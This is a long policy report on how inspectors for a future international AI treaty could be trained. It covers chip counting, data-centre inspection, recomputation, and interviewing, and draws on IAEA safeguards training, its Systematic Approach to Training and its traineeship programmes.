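# Training Pipelines for AI Treaty Verification Specialists

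## What AI treaty verifiers would check and who would employ them

AI treaty verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement on artificial intelligence are complying with it. Such an agreement might cap the number of AI chips a country may hold, ban the development of models above a certain size, or require developers to test their models and report the results. As of December 2026, no AI treaty with inspections exists, and no established programme trains inspectors for one. Most knowledge about training verifiers comes from nuclear and chemical arms control, which built similar workforces over several decades.

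### Declared and undeclared activity

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the most capable general-purpose models, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. In arms control, the process normally begins with a declaration, in which a party formally states what it holds or does. An inspectorate, the trained staff who carry out inspections under the agreement, then compares the declaration with what it finds on site.

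Inspections at a missile factory show how far that comparison holds. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts how thirty American inspectors lived beside a plant at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could establish what came out of Votkinsk, but not whether the Soviet Union was assembling SS-20s in another building a thousand kilometres away.

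Finding undeclared activity is a different job from checking declarations. Verifiers have no list to check against, so they have to work from satellite images, tips from insiders and inconsistent records. They then need a legal right to enter the undeclared site. Arms control treaties sometimes provide that right through a "challenge inspection", which one party can demand at a site it suspects. Staff trained only to check declarations will catch careless cheating but can miss violators who keep forbidden work off the list.

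### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI accelerator is a specialised chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200, that does a huge number of simple multiplications at once. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly to be useful for a large model. An AI data centre is a building full of accelerators, with the power supply and cooling they need and fast network links that let thousands of them work on one problem.

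A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets or improves them. The model makes predictions about its training data, and software measures how wrong they are and adjusts the weights slightly. This process repeats, often for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Because the same accelerators can do both, counting them helps estimate how much training a country could do but gives little evidence of whether it is doing any.

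Verifiers would check hardware partly because nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it is dangerous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to an outside party. Computing power is easier to monitor and control. Developers cannot do without it, and the amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are hard to hide. Inspectors can count accelerators and exporters can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

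AI verification differs from weapons verification in one way that matters for training inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of accelerators can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector who finds a data centre with ten thousand accelerators therefore can't conclude that there is a violation, as a chemical inspector who finds sarin can.

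### What inspectors would have to establish

A treaty might require verifiers to check three things: where AI accelerators are, what they are computing, and whether the evaluation results that developers report are authentic.

Checking the location of chips is the task closest to traditional arms control. A party would declare how many accelerators it has, of what type and in which buildings, and inspectors would visit to check. These checks can also be evaded in familiar ways. Smugglers can divert chips, or someone can tamper with them, before they reach a secure site, and a developer can rent capacity in a country outside the agreement. Verifiers would therefore also have to look beyond the declared buildings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that draws on semiconductor export data, power-grid data and cloud usage patterns. Some verifiers would need to be good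 with trade records and electricity data, and might rarely visit a site.

Checking what the accelerators are computing is harder. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo gives examples of claims to verify, such as that certain machines are doing only inference and no training, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a stake in the matter. The host will not let foreign inspectors check such claims by reading everything on the machines, since that would expose model weights and customers' data. Instruments that measure only power use and network traffic intrude less, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that they cannot show what the machines are computing. Inspectors might close this gap through recomputation, which means repeating a sample of the declared work to see whether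 it gives the declared result.

These methods are still at the pilot stage. Amodo is building a trial recomputation system on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers. A government-funded red team, which plays the cheating party, controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including failures. The tools may look quite different by the time the first class taught from a 2026 syllabus graduates.

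Inspectors would also check evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A treaty might let a developer deploy a model only if it has passed certain evaluations. The inspector would have to establish that someone ran the test as described on the model named in the report, and that the data centre is now running the same model. Some existing chips help with part of this through "confidential computing". The developer and evaluator agree on a piece of code, the developer privately supplies the model, the evaluator privately supplies the test questions, and each learns only the final result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this would withstand everything a state could do to defeat it.

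An authentic result can also come from a poor test. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, warned in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Deciding whether a capability is dangerous requires judgement. A treaty would have to specify whether inspectors make that judgement or only certify the paperwork behind it, and the two jobs call for different people.

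Verification would need human specialists even if future accelerators could report on their own use without revealing secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds such mechanisms attractive where rivals cannot agree on an auditor they both trust. The most optimistic experts estimate that developing them would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Each side would want its own specialists to examine the hardware and software for back doors before trusting the reports. This would shift demand for staff towards chip and security engineers, and interim methods such as audits and self-reporting would need human checkers from the start.

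### Who inspectors work for

Arms control inspectors have had three kinds of employer. In party-on-party inspection, each state sends its own people to check the other, as at Votkinsk. A treaty can also create a new organisation with its own staff, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which fields about 100 international civil servants to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. Or the parties can delegate the job to an existing body, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957 and now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

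The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements that shows how often states have chosen each arrangement. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, came out of a research sprint the centre held in April 2026. It counts 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 (95%) rely on the parties' own staff. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53% use the parties' staff, 26% a body that the treaty set up and 21% an outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties for the same 99 mechanisms, but their percentages agree.

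Their explanation for the pattern is that two governments can organise inspections of each other, but a hundred governments can hardly organise thousands of pairings, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. That seems right, though the evidence is weaker than 99 cases would suggest. The bilateral treaties they name (ABM, SALT I, INF and START) were all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% may partly reflect the habits of those two governments. Counting mechanisms also gives a little-used clause the same weight as a system of routine inspection.

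The choice of employer determines who a training programme would teach. If the United States and China inspected each other, each would need its own corps of national officials, plus staff to host the other side's inspectors and keep them away from unrelated secrets. Each country would probably set up its own school. Chennery and colleagues found that when treaty parties inspect each other, the arrangements concentrate on close access to particular items, while institutional inspectors get access to broader areas. If an AI treaty followed that pattern, national inspectors would need deep knowledge of a few kinds of object, such as the server types the other side had declared.

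A new treaty organisation would recruit people with uneven backgrounds from many countries and would have to train them to a common standard. It would also be responsible for most challenge inspections. Institutional bodies account for only 21% of the mechanisms in the data but 9 of the 13 that involve challenge inspections. They also use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the party-on-party rate, so some of their staff would work mainly with data feeds. It is less certain that challenge inspections would ever take place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to invoke formal challenges against a violator with a great-power patron, and they propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger inspections automatically.

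Pay would be a problem for any public employer. One estimate is that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer working on frontier AI.

Delegating verification to an existing body would avoid the need to build a new institution, and its inspectors would already know how to conduct themselves on a hostile site. They would not know AI, so the programme would have to retrain experienced inspectors in it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reject giving the IAEA this extra duty and argue for a purpose-built inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. Chennery and colleagues also want to lay the groundwork for an international body, but would put bilateral arrangements and government oversight of AI laboratories first. Given the politics of late 2026, their sequence is the safer one to plan around, so the first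 people to need this training will probably be employed by national governments.

### The position in December 2026

Governments and companies took several steps towards common rules in the second half of 2026, but none creates a post for a treaty inspector.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodo reasonably reads this as a request for verification technology, but the request is for research and is not binding.

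The United States and China have since begun to talk. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a new dialogue in which the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), and none of the announced steps gives either country a right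 to inspect the other.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be reached during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Only the independent checks would clearly create work for verifiers. The proposal describes experts examining how developers manage risk, but doesn't mention inspectors visiting states. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's expertise, which could become a source of training. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs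 the support of the United States and China.

The nearest thing to a new verification job is in the American private sector. In September the White House unveiled an accord with AI companies. At the event, the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). On 3 December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board-level review by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves. Stan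 (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The work may turn out to be a useful route into inspection, but it is more likely to teach people how to question an evaluation report than how to find an undeclared data centre.

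## Listing the skills the job requires

The IAEA's safeguards department checks that countries are not using civilian nuclear material and facilities for weapons. To plan its training, it lists the tasks its staff do, works out what a person must know and be able to do for each one, and only then plans lessons. The agency calls this the Systematic Approach to Training (SAT). Planners of a school for AI inspectors could do the same, or they could ask experts in chips, machine learning and arms control what they would teach and divide the weeks among them.

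### The five steps

The IAEA's *Systematic Approach to Training for Nuclear Facility Personnel*, a guide from 2021, divides the method into analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation.

Analysis produces a list of tasks. A panel of experienced workers and trainers breaks a job into "duty areas", such as maintaining pumps and fans, and breaks those into tasks. For each task, the panel records the knowledge, skills and attitudes the worker needs, then removes those that recruits already have. For example, it doesn't need to analyse the physics if the employer only hires people with physics degrees. The initial training covers what is left. For managers and engineers, whose work is mostly judgement, the guide recommends listing competencies instead of physical steps.

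In the design step, trainers turn each task into an objective that states what the trainee must do, under what conditions and to what standard. They also write the test questions before writing any lessons. Written tests suit knowledge and oral tests suit reasoning and communication, but trainers need a performance test to assess practical work. Trainers then prepare lessons and equipment in the development step and teach in the implementation step.

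*The Systematic Approach to Training* (Weichselbraun, Ticevic and colleagues, 2014) describes how the safeguards department uses Kirkpatrick's four-level model to evaluate whether its training worked. The four levels cover whether trainees valued the course, whether they learned from it, whether they work differently afterwards and whether the organisation gets better results.

Suppose a draft syllabus for AI inspectors included six hours on the transformer, the design behind most language models. A planner using the systematic approach to training (SAT) would ask which task an inspector would get wrong without that instruction, while a planner working from the syllabus would ask whether six hours is enough. An inspector who counts accelerators could manage with none of it, but one who reads training code might need sixty hours.

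### Why the IAEA borrowed it from power plants

SAT came to safeguards from nuclear power plants, where regulators in many countries require or strongly recommend it. Vidaurre-Henry, Lichliter and Killeen, who worked on safeguards training and programmes, explained the choice in the IAEA Bulletin (2001). From 1991 the agency had strengthened its safeguards system, particularly for finding undeclared nuclear activities. The new system depended on inspectors' abilities, and the training section wanted to be able to show that each inspector had the required competences, so it adapted a 1996 IAEA guidebook on training power plant staff. Vidaurre-Henry and her colleagues credited SAT with better consistency, efficiency and management control than "curricula-driven" training.

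They were describing their own programme and did not compare inspectors trained in the two ways. The 2021 guide relies on similar evidence, citing decades of use and support from the plants with the best records. SAT has at least remained in use, since an IAEA vacancy notice still online in 2026, *Safeguards Training Officer(P4)*, lists the five steps among the duties of the post. The IAEA has also applied the method to nuclear regulators, whose staff, like inspectors, check other people's work.

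The initial analysis in SAT relies on people who already do the job, which is a problem for AI verification. Weichselbraun and colleagues could ask safeguards staff about their work, but nobody has inspected a data centre under an AI treaty. The IAEA guide offers a substitute called tabletop analysis, in which experts talk through a job without watching anyone do it. Data-centre technicians, hardware security researchers and former arms control inspectors could do this together. The guide also advises owners of new plants to put a condition in the contract that the vendor supply the data needed for the analysis. Governments that fund verification pilots, such as Lucid Computing's test site, could similarly ask for a record of every step a person performed, how long it took and what went wrong.

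SAT also fits some parts of inspection better than others. Plant operators mostly follow written procedures on equipment that nobody has set up to deceive them. The guide says that performance standards are hardest to set for tasks such as weighing evidence. Such tasks are a large part of an inspector's job. It also warns that technical experts tend to leave out interpersonal skills because they know little about them. A panel of only engineers would probably describe sensor installation well but give a poor account of how to question a site manager who objects to the sensor.

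### Turning verification methods into tasks

Researchers have mainly described AI verification as a set of mechanisms. Most of those mechanisms require a person to perform some task, and the panel would have to identify those tasks.

Counting is the simplest case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries declare their AI data centres and chips in a registry. Inspectors would visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If visits were too rare to catch a country moving chips, cameras and controls at the perimeter would cover the time between visits. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) models the declaration on the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA. Krawec's "Hardware Inventory Report" would cover processors, memory, storage,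 networking and cooling as well as AI chips, though no existing body has the power to demand one.

Identifying a chip takes more skill than counting boxes. Accelerators usually sit inside closed servers, so an inspector has to get the host to open the server or trust a serial number that the host's software displays. H100s also hold a private key, a secret number that a chip can use to prove its identity, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a determined state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cheaper option, adhesive glitter. The flakes set in a random pattern that is hard to copy, and an inspector can photograph it and compare the photograph with the pattern on the next visit.

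The rules of a treaty add arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. To apply these limits, staff must convert other chips into H100-equivalents and then estimate how much training they could do:

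operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Sixteen H100s running at half that speed would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. One hidden rack of this size therefore matters much less than a hundred such racks working together.

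Harack and colleagues see three uses for physical inspection: checking all the hardware in a data centre at the start, rechecking small parts of it after a repair or a challenge, and making random visits for anything that inspectors can only verify on site. The initial check would include comparing the building with its declared design, tracing connections and confirming that the site contains no other equipment. They think this would expose few secrets, because a person walking through a data centre mostly sees the layout, inventory and cabling they came to check. Inspectors would also have to look for tampering, and smaller electronics make illicit devices easier to hide.

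AI chips fail regularly, and operators want to replace them quickly. Each replacement is a chance to bring in altered hardware, so Harack and colleagues would have an inspector watch. If a broken or idle chip stays in place, the inspector would have to confirm that it is off by finding every power supply to the machine, measuring each one and sealing the switch.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes network taps, which record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power draw. The installer has to place a network tap where no traffic can bypass it and show the host that it does not leak data. According to Harack and colleagues, power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data from a running model under some conditions, whereas aggregated readings do not pose the same danger. The installer must therefore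 set a power sensor to the agreed sampling rate and be able to prove that it is using that rate. Baker and colleagues list the design of suitable taps and sensors among the open problems, so nobody can write out every step of this task yet.

In recomputation, the host first gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The verifier then chooses which parts of the work to rerun, so the host can't prepare only those. Someone must draw the sample, rerun it on machines both sides trust, and decide whether a small numerical difference is normal. A host could also write code that passes a partial rerun while hiding other work. Baker and colleagues want automatic tests for such code, but how to build them is also an unsolved research problem.

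Until the tests exist, a person may have to read the code. Harack and colleagues call this person an "assessor", who judges compliance from code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility. They doubt that a human could add much to what software finds in a petabyte of training data, but think people would be more useful for reviewing short documents, such as a plan for running a model. As a safeguard, they suggest letting the assessor send out only one bit per judgement, compliant or not. That would protect the host's secrets but also stop the assessor from explaining the finding. Governments would have to trust the assessor's training instead, which is a good reason to give this job the hardest entry test.

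Interviews need no new technology. Scher and colleagues would use them, along with whistleblowers, to check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research, which might leave little trace in hardware. An interviewer would need to know enough machine learning to recognise a banned project from a harmless-sounding description. It is uncertain how often interviews would work. Baker and colleagues point out that success depends on how well the people involved can lie, and a host can put its most loyal staff forward.

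The table lists these tasks in the form SAT requires. It is a first draft for an expert panel to correct, and no inspectorate has tried the suggested tests.

| Task | Who needs it | Knowledge | Practical skill | Test of competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count and identify accelerators | Every inspector | Server types, serial numbers, random sampling | Find listed chips in a working hall and record differences | Check a sample that contains planted errors |
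| Compare a building with its declared design | Every inspector | Floor plans, cooling, power and cable routes | Walk a site with drawings and notice missing rooms or extra cables | Find planted changes in a mock hall |
| Check for tampering | Every inspector for seals, specialist for electronics | How people defeat seals and enclosures, where they hide devices | Compare seals with earlier photographs, examine circuit boards | Sort intact items from altered ones without knowing the mix |
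| Confirm that machines are off | Every inspector | Power feeds, batteries, standby modes | Trace, measure and seal each supply | Find the one live server in a rack that looks dead |
| Watch a repair | Every inspector | Normal repair steps | Track each part in and out without holding up the work | Spot a swapped part in a staged repair |
| Install network taps and power sensors | Specialist | Network layouts, what readings can leak | Cover every route, set the agreed sampling rate | Capture a known signal while a second engineer looks for leaks |
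| Sample and recompute work | Specialist | How training proceeds, causes of small numerical differences | Draw the sample, rerun it, judge the result | Separate honest records from falsified ones |
| Read training logs and code | Specialist | Machine learning, ways to disguise a training run | Trace a run from plan to code to log | Find a concealed run in realistic records |
| Interview staff | Every inspector, with a specialist for research bans | Treaty rights, the host's organisation, research terms | Ask open questions and follow up inconsistencies | Question a role-player whose story conflicts with the records |
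| Check a country's account of its chips | Headquarters analyst | Trade data, electricity use, the arithmetic of training | Compare declarations with outside evidence and state the uncertainty | Assess a fictional country with a known answer |

### Which skills everyone needs

The IAEA divides its safeguards department into inspectors and technical staff, and the technical staff include people who maintain equipment, analyse samples and evaluate information. An AI inspectorate would need a similar division, because very few people could do everything in the table well.

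A workable rule is that every inspector needs a skill if they might have to use it before a specialist arrives, or if they need it to tell that a specialist is required. All inspectors should therefore be able to recognise a disturbed seal and know what a working network tap looks like. They don't need to be able to find a back door in a circuit, and they should leave installing taps to an engineer.

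Every role requires some skills that aren't listed as separate tasks. An inspector must know what the treaty allows them to ask for, take notes that will hold up in a dispute and avoid looking at what the treaty excludes. Inspectors also need to be taught how to observe. The IAEA taught inspectors what signs of undeclared nuclear work look like, then found that it needed another course, called "Enhanced Observational Skills", on how to notice, remember and interpret them. These skills would be hard to learn on the job in a data hall with hundreds of identical racks.

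Headquarters analysts work mainly from records. Krawec describes how IAEA analysts each follow a set of countries and spend between five minutes and an hour a day reviewing news, scientific papers and other public material that software has collected and tagged. The AI equivalent might look at chip shipments, company announcements and patent filings. Analysts can also do some field work. The IAEA's notice for a *Safeguards Evaluator (P4) (Multiple Positions)* describes a post that mostly involves reviewing reports and improving methods but also includes some verification in the field. An analyst who has seen how a host counts its servers will probably read the next declaration with more suspicion.

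The panel should analyse some jobs in more detail than others. The 2021 IAEA guide sorts roles into three grades and reserves the most thorough analysis for those in which mistakes could directly affect a reactor. In an AI inspectorate, the top grade should probably cover the roles that involve installing taps and detecting tampering. A badly placed tap would spoil every later reading and might expose the host's model weights. An analyst's spreadsheet mistake is easier to fix because colleagues can go back to the same data.

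### One task as a training objective

The table's requirement that inspectors be able to "count and identify accelerators" is still too vague to test. SAT requires an action, the conditions under which the trainee performs it and a pass standard.

The standard should follow from what the inspectorate wants to detect. Suppose a site declares 1,024 accelerators and 5% of the entries are false, because the chips are missing or a different model. If an inspector checks *n* entries at random, the chance of picking no false ones is about 0.95ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% at *n* = 59, so a sample of 59 has at least a 95% chance of including a false entry.

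The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every false entry in the sample. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching the cheating falls to about 78%. If they recognise nine in ten, a slightly larger sample of 66 brings it back to 95%. Nine in ten is therefore a reasonable pass mark, as the inspectorate can make up for the remaining errors with a few more checks. The objective could read:

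> The trainee will receive a camera, a declaration giving the model, serial number and rack position of 1,024 accelerators, and a list of 66 to check. The trainee will locate and identify each accelerator on the list and record every difference from the declaration, working with a host technician who is the only person allowed to touch the equipment. The trainee must finish within one working day, find at least nine of ten planted discrepancies, report no more than one false discrepancy and photograph only the agreed items.

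Under SAT, smaller "enabling" objectives would support this one. The trainee should be able to tell common server models apart, explain why the host must not see the list in advance, and describe how someone could fake a serial number. A former data-centre technician may already be able to tell the models apart and could skip that lesson.

One test is not enough, because a trainee who recognises only 70% of false entries would still have about a 15% chance of finding at least nine out of ten planted ones. Requiring two passes cuts this to about 2%. But roughly one in six trainees who recognise 95% of false entries would fail at least one of the two tests, so the school should allow resits.

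The figures would change with the treaty. Five per cent of 1,024 is 51 accelerators, about three times what Scher and colleagues' draft would allow outside a monitored facility. An inspectorate would have to make about three times as many checks to detect 16 missing H100s at this site. Trainers should test the one-day limit with experienced technicians before they fail anyone for exceeding it, since opening dozens of servers could easily take longer.

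### Would verification hardware make inspectors unnecessary?

A government might hesitate to train people for work that hardware could soon do. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong security features in chips could eventually let regulators govern a chip without knowing where it is. Scher and colleagues expect fewer inspections as such features mature. Harack and colleagues say that repeatedly inspecting every chip would be infeasible because there are millions of them. With automated checks, the host would also not have to admit foreign inspectors, who would remember what they saw.

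But the hardware isn't ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure on-chip location was at least two years away. They estimated that a tamper-proof device that sits beside an existing chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit. Two years later, the verification systems at Amodo and Lucid Computing are still pilots. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The draft superintelligence treaty likewise starts by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to chips. If governments reached an agreement in the next year or two, people would have to do much of the checking.

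The substitution works better for some tasks than for others. A person can find and count chips with little equipment, but can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing by standing beside it. Inspectors would need access to code and records, or a trusted cluster on which to repeat the work. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things that still need to be built. Early inspectors could probably establish with some confidence where declared chips are, but would be much less sure what the chips were doing.

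Mature hardware would take over most of the counting and much of the routine recomputation. Software might also read more of the logs, especially if rival states could agree on an AI system to examine each other's records, an idea Scher and Thiergart raise.

Other work would remain, and some would grow. Specialists could look for back doors by comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design. Someone would have to fit devices to existing chips and later check those devices for tampering. Harack and colleagues warn that physical access might let a state defeat even confidential computing. Inspectors would also be useful at the factories that make the most advanced AI chips, where they could confirm that every chip leaves with the required features. Scher and Thiergart put the number of these factories at fewer than 20.

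A device can monitor only the chip it is attached to, so finding hidden data centres would still take interviewers, analysts and people who can inspect suspected sites. They would also have to investigate alarms, for example to find out whether a sensor stopped transmitting because a cable failed or because the host cut it.

A school could teach chip counting as a short module and drop it once the hardware can report the count automatically. Tamper detection, interviewing and the investigation of suspicious sites deserve more time, because inspectors will probably still need those skills after that.

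## Degrees, traineeships and junior posts that lead into inspection

How long an inspectorate must train its recruits depends on what they already know. The IAEA mostly hires people in mid-career who have a technical degree and several years of work experience. It therefore has less to teach them, but candidates have to get that experience elsewhere first. Several programmes have tried to help, though few recorded what their trainees went on to do.

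### What the IAEA asks of applicants

In 2001, according to the IAEA Bulletin, applicants needed a degree in nuclear science, chemistry, physics, engineering or electronics, although an accounting degree could also count. They needed at least six years of relevant experience in the nuclear field for a post at P-3, a middle grade on the United Nations professional scale, and ten for P-4, the next grade up. The agency preferred people who had helped run nuclear facilities and wanted some experience of safeguards.

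The terms are now a little looser. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice, sets a minimum of five years' experience, "preferably in the nuclear field". It adds information analysis and international relations to the list of accepted degrees, as long as the applicant specialised in something relevant to nuclear technology. Applicants must know something about the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to disposing of spent fuel) and have analysed data and written reports in English. Verification experience is now desirable but not required. The IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, a laboratory-based post advertised in 2026, has the same five-year minimum.

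IAEA inspectors have always had varied backgrounds. In 2001, 26% had a background in nuclear physics and related sciences and 20% in nuclear engineering. Chemists made up 14%, chemical or metallurgical engineers 9%, and mechanical or electrical engineers 13%. Another 7% came from fields such as accounting and economics. A senior training officer explained in the IAEA Bulletin's *Training Nuclear Watchdogs* (2006) that the agency looks for different people in different years because each inspection team needs a mix of backgrounds and the gaps to be filled change.

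*A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) puts applications at about 250 a year and hires at 15 to 25, so 6 to 10% of applicants were hired. Nobody can judge how selective that is without knowing how many applicants met the minimum requirements. The pool is also small for an employer that recruits worldwide. The travel may put people off, since inspectors spend around 100 days a year on the road, much of it at remote sites.

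Someone who graduates at 23 can't meet a five-year minimum for work experience until 28, and in 2006 new inspectors were typically in their thirties. Other employers decide what candidates learn in the meantime. Graduates in countries with reactors can work at a power plant or for the regulator, while those elsewhere may have no way to get relevant experience. The inspectors of 2001 came from 69 countries, but most were from industrialised ones, which the IAEA Bulletin attributed partly to the supply of experienced professionals in countries with an advanced nuclear industry. An inspectorate that requires extensive experience and also wants staff from all countries therefore has to help some candidates get that experience.

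### The Safeguards Traineeship

The IAEA's main attempt to do this is the Safeguards Traineeship, which began in 1983 and takes young graduates from countries with little or no nuclear industry. The agency's web page, *Safeguards training*, gives its length as ten months, but the programme descriptions sent to governments, *2025 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* and *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026), give about eight. Eight is the better figure to plan with, because those documents set the terms for actual intakes.

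A candidate's government has to nominate them, and a committee in Vienna then weighs their education, experience, age and English. Candidates need a first degree in science or engineering, and the IAEA prefers that they also have two years of work or graduate study. It favors candidates from countries that have few nationals on its staff, or that have no nuclear industry or a small or growing one.

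The teaching starts well below the level an inspector needs. Trainees study basic nuclear physics, radiation protection, reactor physics, radiochemistry, how nuclear facilities operate and introductory safeguards procedures. They train mostly in Vienna, with some time at nuclear sites elsewhere.

The programme is small and fairly cheap. It offered up to eight places in 2025 and offers up to nine in 2027. A trainee receives about €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 in each later month, or roughly €17,350 over eight months. Nine stipends therefore cost about €156,000, plus flights, insurance and teaching. Even if the IAEA hired all nine trainees, it would still need 6 to 16 more inspectors at its 2016 rate of hiring.

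Trainees are not promised a job. They and their governments must acknowledge this in writing, and afterwards the trainees compete for posts with everyone else. Neither the programme descriptions nor the web page gives the number of trainees who became inspectors.

Paulus Nangonya, an engineer from Namibia whom the IAEA Bulletin profiled in 2006, went from trainee to inspector. He had studied applied electronics in Shanghai, where his final project was a system for steering heavy machinery by radio. A professor noticed that it would be useful in a nuclear meltdown and asked if he had considered the IAEA. He took the traineeship in 2002 and then applied for an inspector's post, which a shortage that year of people who understood instruments helped him get. At 29 he was the youngest inspector the agency had ever had.

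Nangonya started university in 1996, so he could not have had six years of professional experience when the IAEA hired him. The agency presumably made an exception or appointed him at a lower grade. Most trainees would face the same problem, because eight months in Vienna fall well short of five years of experience. The traineeship can lead to an inspector's job if the trainee gains the remaining experience in a post at home, for instance at the national nuclear regulator. Staffing those national bodies is one of the programme's stated aims, so the programme can succeed even if a trainee never returns to Vienna.

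Alimehri and Nicula-Golovei's *Supporting future nuclear safeguards professionals* describes the agency's other junior routes. Students and recent graduates can do internships. Junior Professional Officers are young staff who come to the IAEA under agreements with their governments. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellowship, which started in 2020, gives scholarships and a possible internship to as many as 150 women a year. It is far larger than the traineeship, but it covers the whole nuclear field, and only some of its fellows have any involvement with safeguards.

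### Courses at universities and policy institutes

Academic centres teach safeguards to more people than the traineeship does, usually for much less time. Many of their students will never inspect anything.

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a policy institute near the IAEA, held its first course on safeguards in June 2019. Over a week, 20 people heard 14 lectures and toured the agency's safeguards laboratories (VCDNP, 2019). Many were diplomats posted to Vienna, and others came from foreign ministries and regulators. *Safeguards for Policymakers* (VCDNP, 2023), the timetable for a later round, starts with the fuel cycle and the history of safeguards, then covers the law, inspectors' tools and cases of states that broke the rules. It also includes a midweek visit to the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant.

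A course like this trains the people inspectors deal with. It is worth funding because an official who understands why inspectors ask for something is less likely to refuse it out of caution. But counting the participants as future inspectors would be a mistake. The centre measured participants' satisfaction in 2019 and found that they were satisfied.

Texas A&M University's Nuclear Security Science and Policy Institute has put its beginners' material online. Its *Introduction to Nuclear Safeguards* (2024) takes about three hours and has no prerequisites, so students can quickly find out whether the subject interests them. The Politecnico di Milano and the European Nuclear Education Network run a specialised master's course in safeguards, and the IAEA supplies some of the lectures and workshops.

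Attendance is the usual measure of success. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA trained more than 358 experts from 147 states, mostly people who keep national records of nuclear material, and its e-learning platform passed 14,800 registered users. These figures measure how many people the training reached, but not how many of them could now do a job that they couldn't do before.

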